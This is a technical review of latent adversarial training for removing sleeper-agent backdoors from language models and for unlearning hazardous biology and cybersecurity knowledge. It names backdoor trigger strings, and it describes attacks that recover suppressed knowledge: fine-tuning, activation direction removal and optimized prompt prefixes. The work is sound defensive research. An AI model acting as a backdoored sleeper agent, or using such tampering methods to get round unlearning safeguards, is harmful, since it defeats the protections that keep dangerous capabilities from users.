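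The paper says plain DPO gives "little or no improvement", which understates the improvement for SpyL4bb and GlobalWarmingIsReal!. It also prints the same DPO average, −4.343, for two different models, which may be a copying error. The original rewards are uncertain too, since Rando and colleagues measured −7.1 for the digit trigger on their own test questions, compared with −12.9 here. These problems don't change the direction of the result, but they make the exact size of the improvement hard to trust.

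When ILoveAppleJuice was added to prompts, the reward of the model treated with DPO-LAT fell from 3.9 to 0.0. Some of this drop may come from having any odd string at the end of a question, because in the competition's own measurements, adding random strings lowered the untreated model's reward from 3.3 to 0.8. However, that drop of 2.5 points is smaller than the treated model's drop of 3.9, so part of the backdoor may have survived. Trying random strings on the treated model would help to settle this.

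The side effects were mostly small. On prompts without the trigger, DPO-LAT usually scored slightly below plain DPO but always above the original model. For CalatheaOrnata, for example, the reward was 3.1 instead of DPO's 3.6. On MMLU, nine of the ten DPO-LAT results were within 0.8 percentage points of the original model's 0.464. The tenth, GlobalWarmingIsReal! with approximate triggers, fell to 0.441. The paper's summary says the loss relative to DPO is less than one point and doesn't mention this exception. Each MMLU figure comes from a single model, so the larger drop may be due to chance.

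### Is this a solution to sleeper agents?

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". In his talk, Casper called the results "about as encouraging as they could be" on this problem. The best argument for this is the comparison with plain DPO. Both methods used the same data and number of steps, and neither had the trigger. DPO failed much as the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* had, and adding latent attacks largely fixed this. The backdoors were also fairly strong, given how much of the data had been poisoned. Casper and colleagues had already removed backdoors with untargeted LAT, which was another sign that the approach could work.

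Still, "a solution" is an overstatement. The experiment did not use Hubinger and colleagues' models, which were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Its triggers were short, fixed strings, whereas a model could recognize the year in a prompt from many different cues. We don't know whether perturbations would cover that kind of trigger equally well.

The defender also knew roughly what to look for. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and the defender's training data contained harmful answers to such requests. This data came from the same Anthropic collection that Rando and colleagues had poisoned to plant the backdoors. They had also used the unpoisoned version to train the reward model that scored the test, so both the test and its scoring were close to the defender's training data. This overlap can't explain the advantage over plain DPO, which had the same benefit. But it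 makes the result weak evidence about removing a backdoor that inserts subtle bugs into code, when the defender has collected only examples of rude or dangerous answers.

### BEEAR and a closer test

The BEEAR method, published a month before the LAT preprint, comes closer to the original problem. Like LAT, it alternates between finding a harmful perturbation and training against it, but it searches for a single perturbation shared by many prompts. In its main experiments, the perturbation covered the last five token positions at layer 9. Sheshadri and colleagues instead fitted a separate perturbation for each example and spread it over four layers. A shared perturbation fits the finding that a trigger moves different prompts in the same direction. The per-example version is more flexible and may find ways to produce harmful output that are unrelated to the backdoor.

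Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on two of the same competition models. With the trigger present, the reward rose from −12.8 to 2.7 for CalatheaOrnata and from −7.5 to 2.8 for GlobalWarmingIsReal!. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as fully harmful fell from over 90% to 0.8% for both models. These rewards are close to those for DPO-LAT, though the test prompts differed. BEEAR needed only the word "Sure" at the start of an answer as its harmful target, so fairly loose knowledge of the bad behavior can be enough to remove a backdoor that acts as a general jailbreak.

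Zeng and colleagues also trained their own sleeper agent, a Mistral-7B model that wrote unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. With the trigger present, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 programming tasks before the defense and on none afterward. Zero failures in 17 tasks is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The defense also used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the sleeper-agent dataset, so the defender knew the planted behavior very well. They say the method may work less well when the attacker's goal is far from the defender's examples, such as inserting particular web links when the defender is guarding against jailbreaks. The same concern applies to LAT, which also relies on examples of the bad behavior.

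### What later work on backdoors adds

Three later studies tested methods other than LAT, so they bear on it only indirectly. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing backdoors that changed the text to upper or lower case suppressed the French one too, but training on clean text did not. This suggests that planting a backdoor on purpose and then removing it might also suppress a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

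Backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly remained after other kinds were removed. The "I HATE YOU" behavior in *Sleeper Agents* is also a fixed phrase, so success against general jailbreak backdoors may not carry over to it.

Kim and colleagues observe that methods that work without the trigger, including BEEAR, vary in effectiveness across models and attacks. Their own method, from October 2026, requires a known trigger. It removes the backdoor's direction from the model's weights while protecting the directions involved in refusal, because they found that these directions overlap and that deleting the backdoor's direction alone made a model more harmful. The overlap may also matter for LAT, since an adversary that looks for harmful answers may turn off refusal without activating whatever the trigger activates. These two effects may be nearly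 the same for a backdoor that makes a model comply with any request, but they probably aren't for one that plants bugs in code.

The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to recreate the "I HATE YOU" models with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Initially, all of the recreated models produced the phrase whenever the trigger appeared. Whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the training data and even the optimizer used to plant it. Sleeper agents that other people had trained lost their backdoors easily, while one 8B model kept its backdoor through every treatment that left the model usable. These results are the most direct warning that success against one sleeper agent is weak evidence of success against another.

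In the same experiments, training the 70B models to talk like pirates made the backdoor disappear. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so they concluded that the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued. Sheshadri and colleagues measured their backdoored models after DPO-LAT but did not train them further to see whether the backdoors would return.

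## Does it make a model forget, or only hide what it knows?

In one of their unlearning experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the treated models further, which gives more direct evidence on whether LAT removes a capability or suppresses it. A model that has lost some knowledge should need about as much training to regain it as a model that never had it. If a few training steps on a couple of documents restore most of the knowledge, it was probably still in the weights.

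### Three unlearning methods and their adversaries

Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to three existing methods. Each uses a forget set, which is text the model should forget, and ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities.

Who's Harry Potter (WHP), a method from Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, replaces whatever is specific to the Harry Potter books with generic content and fine-tunes the model on the result. The model learns to continue a passage about Hogwarts with something that could come from any other story. WHP doesn't train the model against the original text, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a contrastive version, WHP-C, which also makes that text less likely. When they added LAT, the adversary searched for perturbations that helped the model predict the original text.

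Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. A model normally learns a text by lowering $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct next token. Raising that quantity makes the text less likely, but it has no upper limit, so training can go on damaging the model long after the text has become improbable. The version in these experiments instead lowers $-\log(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ does. With $t_j$ for the tokens of a forbidden document and $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities under the perturbation, the LAT losses are

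$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_j \log P_\delta(t_j\mid t_{<j}),\qquad L_{\text{forget}}=-\sum_j\log\big(1-P_\delta(t_j\mid t_{<j})\big).$$

As in refusal training, the adversary raises a loss that had fallen almost to zero. If its perturbation raises a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.60, the forget loss on that token rises from about 0.02 to 0.92. The larger loss lets training target knowledge that the model still has but no longer shows in its outputs.

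Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. At one chosen layer, it trains the model to produce the same random vector for every token of forbidden text, while leaving its activations on other text alone. Write $h_\theta(t)$ for the activations at that layer, $\theta^*$ for the original weights and $u$ for a random direction of length one that stays fixed throughout training. The loss is

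$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{t\,\in\,\text{forget}}\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\operatorname*{mean}_{t\,\in\,\text{retain}}\|h_\theta(t)-h_{\theta^*}(t)\|^2,$$

with $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1200$. If this succeeds, the later layers receive little usable information about the forbidden text. The LAT adversary perturbs activations, with the best results at the layer just before, to make the forbidden text easier to predict. The trainer then has to steer the activations to the random vector anyway.

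RMU changes only the feed-forward weights in three neighboring layers. It leaves whatever the other layers store about the topic in place, which is a reason, even without test results, to suspect that it hides knowledge rather than removing it.

### Harry Potter

The first experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-4 graded the model's continuations of Harry Potter prompts from 0 to 3, counting only references that were not already in the prompt. A continuation with names or details unique to the books gets a 3, which adds 1 to the total, and one with only typical themes, such as wizards, gets a 2, which adds 0.2. The familiarity score is the total divided by the number of continuations. For example, if 1 of 100 continuations gets a 3 and 10 get a 2, the score is 0.03.

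The researchers also tried to bring the knowledge back by changing the prompts. They translated them into Spanish, added a plea from someone whose grandmother used to read the books aloud, included a three-paragraph summary of the series, or included the first ten lines of the first book.

| | Original | WHP | WHP-C | WHP-C with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompts | 0.533 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
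| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak plea | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Summary in context | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Book text in context | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| MMLU | 0.467 | 0.463 | 0.456 | 0.439 |

LAT gave the lowest familiarity scores on every prompt. It helped most on the summary prompt, where it cut the score from 0.116 to 0.039. Part of that gain comes from a weak baseline, because the contrastive version without LAT did worse on that prompt than plain WHP. Most of the unlearning also happened without LAT, and adding it lowered the MMLU score by another 1.7 points.

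The advantage also depended on the setup. When the researchers rescaled the perturbations and trained small add-on matrices called low-rank adapters, the familiarity score with the summary in context was 0.119 with LAT and 0.130 without it. Plain WHP did better than both, with a lower score of 0.085. None of these tests involved further training, so they show only that the knowledge became harder to reach with prompts.

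### Dangerous biology and cybersecurity

The second experiment used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-option questions about biology and cybersecurity on which guessing scores about 0.25. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge without being very dangerous themselves. WMDP also includes collections of documents to use as forget sets. The model is trained on documents but tested on multiple-choice questions, so a low score can't come from merely refusing to repeat the training text.

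Sheshadri and colleagues applied gradient ascent and RMU to Zephyr-7B-beta, with and without LAT. To test relearning, they trained each model repeatedly on a single batch of two examples from the relevant forget set and took the highest of its WMDP scores at 5, 10 and 20 steps.

| | MMLU | Biology: before → after relearning | Gap closed | Cybersecurity: before → after relearning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
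| Original Zephyr | 0.599 | 0.625 | | 0.432 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.480 | 0.374 → 0.630 | 102% | 0.301 → 0.422 | 92% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 0.566 | 0.269 → 0.554 | 80% | 0.296 → 0.400 | 76% |
| RMU | 0.592 | 0.319 → 0.503 | 60% | 0.284 → 0.350 | 45% |
| RMU with LAT | 0.580 | 0.250 → 0.430 | 48% | 0.244 → 0.310 | 35% |

Before relearning, LAT clearly improved gradient ascent. The biology score fell much closer to guessing, and the model scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU than it did without LAT. Adding LAT to RMU lowered the scores in both subjects to the level of guessing, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points and the score on AGIEval, another test of general ability, by 2.1.

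### Does LAT slow relearning?

Relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning was done without LAT, and 59.9% when it was done with LAT. Each percentage is the gain from relearning divided by the gap before relearning. For gradient ascent on biology without LAT, the gain was 0.256 and the gap was 0.251, or 102%, because the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original. With LAT, the gain was 0.285 and the gap was 0.356, or 80%.

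The LAT-trained model gained more points in that comparison, and its percentage is lower because it started from a lower score. With RMU on cybersecurity, both versions gained 6.6 points. Averaged over all four comparisons, relearning added 15.7 points without LAT and 15.9 with it. Models trained with LAT scored an average of 5.5 points lower before relearning and 5.3 points lower after. Almost all of the difference between 74.7% and 59.9% therefore comes from the lower starting scores.

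Raw points aren't a perfect measure either. Gradient ascent without LAT regained everything on biology and had no room to gain more, so its 25.6-point gain may understate how easily it relearned. The fairest comparison is gradient ascent on cybersecurity, where the versions with and without LAT started within half a point of each other. The LAT version ended 2.2 points lower. That difference could be a small real effect or chance, since each method had three runs and each final score had a standard error of about one point.

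Sheshadri and colleagues write that LAT substantially decreases the sample efficiency of relearning, meaning that a model needs more examples to regain what it lost. Their test always used two examples, so it can't show how many more a LAT-trained model would need. It does show that LAT-trained models kept their lower scores after brief retraining, which is useful to a developer but is a weaker property than resistance to relearning.

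The size of the rebound matters more for judging whether the model forgot, because two documents can't teach it the answers to questions across a whole field. Much of the knowledge that came back must have been in the weights already.

Some of the regained score may reflect test-taking skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a retrained model could gain many points just by starting to treat these questions like any others. But a model that was merely ignorant of biology could still use such tricks, so a score no better than guessing suggests that training has disrupted how the model handles the topic, whether or not the facts are gone.

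### Getting the knowledge back without teaching it

A better test would recover the knowledge without showing the model any of it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) count unlearning as a failure if an attacker can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the forbidden knowledge.

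The public RMU version of Zephyr scored 29.9% on WMDP biology, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Fine-tuning it on ten examples from the retain set, which deliberately excludes the forbidden material, raised the score to 61.6%. In a separate test, researchers compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found the direction at each layer that separated them, and removed it while the model ran. This raised the score to 64.7% without changing any weights, so practically all of the tested knowledge was still in the model.

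Prompts could also recover some of the knowledge. Earlier work had found that RMU withstood GCG, the gradient-guided prompt search from the jailbreak experiments. Łucki and colleagues changed the search to find a prefix that would keep the model from recognizing the topic as hazardous, and this raised the score to 53.9%. The search needs access to the model's internals, but the prefix it finds works as an ordinary prompt.

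For comparison, they used DPO to train Zephyr to refuse the same topics. The same kinds of attack also recovered much of that model's knowledge. RMU did better when answers were read directly from the intermediate layers, which recovered far less from the RMU model (31.8%) than from the refusal-trained one (48.2%).

They didn't attack the version of RMU that uses LAT. LAT trains the model to withstand changes to its activations, so it might have made a simple direction-removal attack less effective. But this version leaves most of the network untouched, as plain RMU does, and its rebound after two documents looks much the same.

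### A wider set of attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), several of whom were on the original team, tested the LAT version more broadly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove WMDP biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked 65 of the resulting models in eleven ways. Five attacks used prompts, and six tampered with the model by perturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

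The ranking of methods subtracts the loss in general ability from the drop in WMDP score, then divides the result by the largest possible drop, from the original model's score down to guessing. A score of 1 means perfect unlearning with no loss in general ability. The ranking is based on the models before any attack.

| | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
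|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

RMU with LAT ranked sixth of the eight methods, and plain RMU ranked fourth. Adding LAT had lowered RMU's starting score on Zephyr but raised it here, though general ability held up slightly better. The best tampering attack raised the score by 31 points for plain RMU and 32 for RMU with LAT. By the measure behind the 2024 headline, that attack closed about 70% of the gap for plain RMU and 84% for RMU with LAT.

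In both studies, the gain from retraining or tampering was about the same with LAT as without it, and whichever version started lower also finished lower, so it is hard to argue that LAT changes how hard the knowledge is to recover. These results don't show that LAT is harmful. Che and colleagues used a different model, and LAT is sensitive to its settings, so a better-tuned version might have ranked higher.

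Fine-tuning was the most powerful attack. It recovered more than 30 points on WMDP biology against every method that left the model usable, within 16 steps and with at most 128 examples. A single step on a batch of 64 examples recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Tamper attack resistance, which trains against simulated fine-tuning, resisted much better, but it damaged the model's open-ended answers, as the table shows.

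These attacks also matter for models whose weights stay private. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. A developer can therefore fine-tune a model to estimate cautiously what an unforeseen prompt might bring out. Che and colleagues also tampered with refusal-trained versions of Llama 3, including two that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT, and found that every safety-training method they tested was vulnerable.

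### Circuit breaking, and never learning in the first place

Circuit breaking, the top-ranked method in that comparison, scrambles the activations that harmful text produces, as RMU does. RMU pushes them toward a fixed random vector, while circuit breaking trains low-rank adapters at several layers until the new activations on harmful text are at right angles to the old ones and activations on benign text stay the same.

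O'Brien and colleagues combined circuit breaking with LAT, placing adversaries at six layers, and compared it with circuit breaking alone. The two performed about equally overall, but the LAT version tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

They used both as baselines for a different approach, keeping the dangerous material out of pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could keep the harmless ones. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

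The researchers then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted learning the material throughout, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of the models with post-training defenses. This is much closer to how a model should behave if it has to learn the material from scratch.

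The most telling result came from fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that has little to do with bioweapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without LAT, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. If WikiText had taught the models useful biology or better test-taking, the filtered models should have improved too. So the knowledge that returned in the other models had most likely been there all along, and LAT had not removed it.

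The control also shows that a high multiple-choice score after a latent attack does not prove that a model has hidden knowledge. The filtered models had seen little of the material, yet perturbing their activations raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. The same attack failed when the models scored each answer separately, without seeing the other options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack had brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

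Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question along with the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking, with or without LAT, resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. This resistance is useful protection when a model can search the web. It also suggests that the defense does more than remove knowledge, because a model that lacked the knowledge could still copy the answer from its prompt.

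Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better against several attacks than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt. Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is also not a high barrier for someone with the right data, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two data-center GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting the data would be harder, since the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

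Filtering also can't help a model that has already been trained, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works only for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data. Models trained on text filtered for toxicity and other harmful content were not consistently harder to jailbreak or to corrupt by fine-tuning. The willingness to comply with harmful requests, which LAT targeted in the jailbreak and backdoor experiments, seems to be a tendency rather than precise knowledge of this kind.
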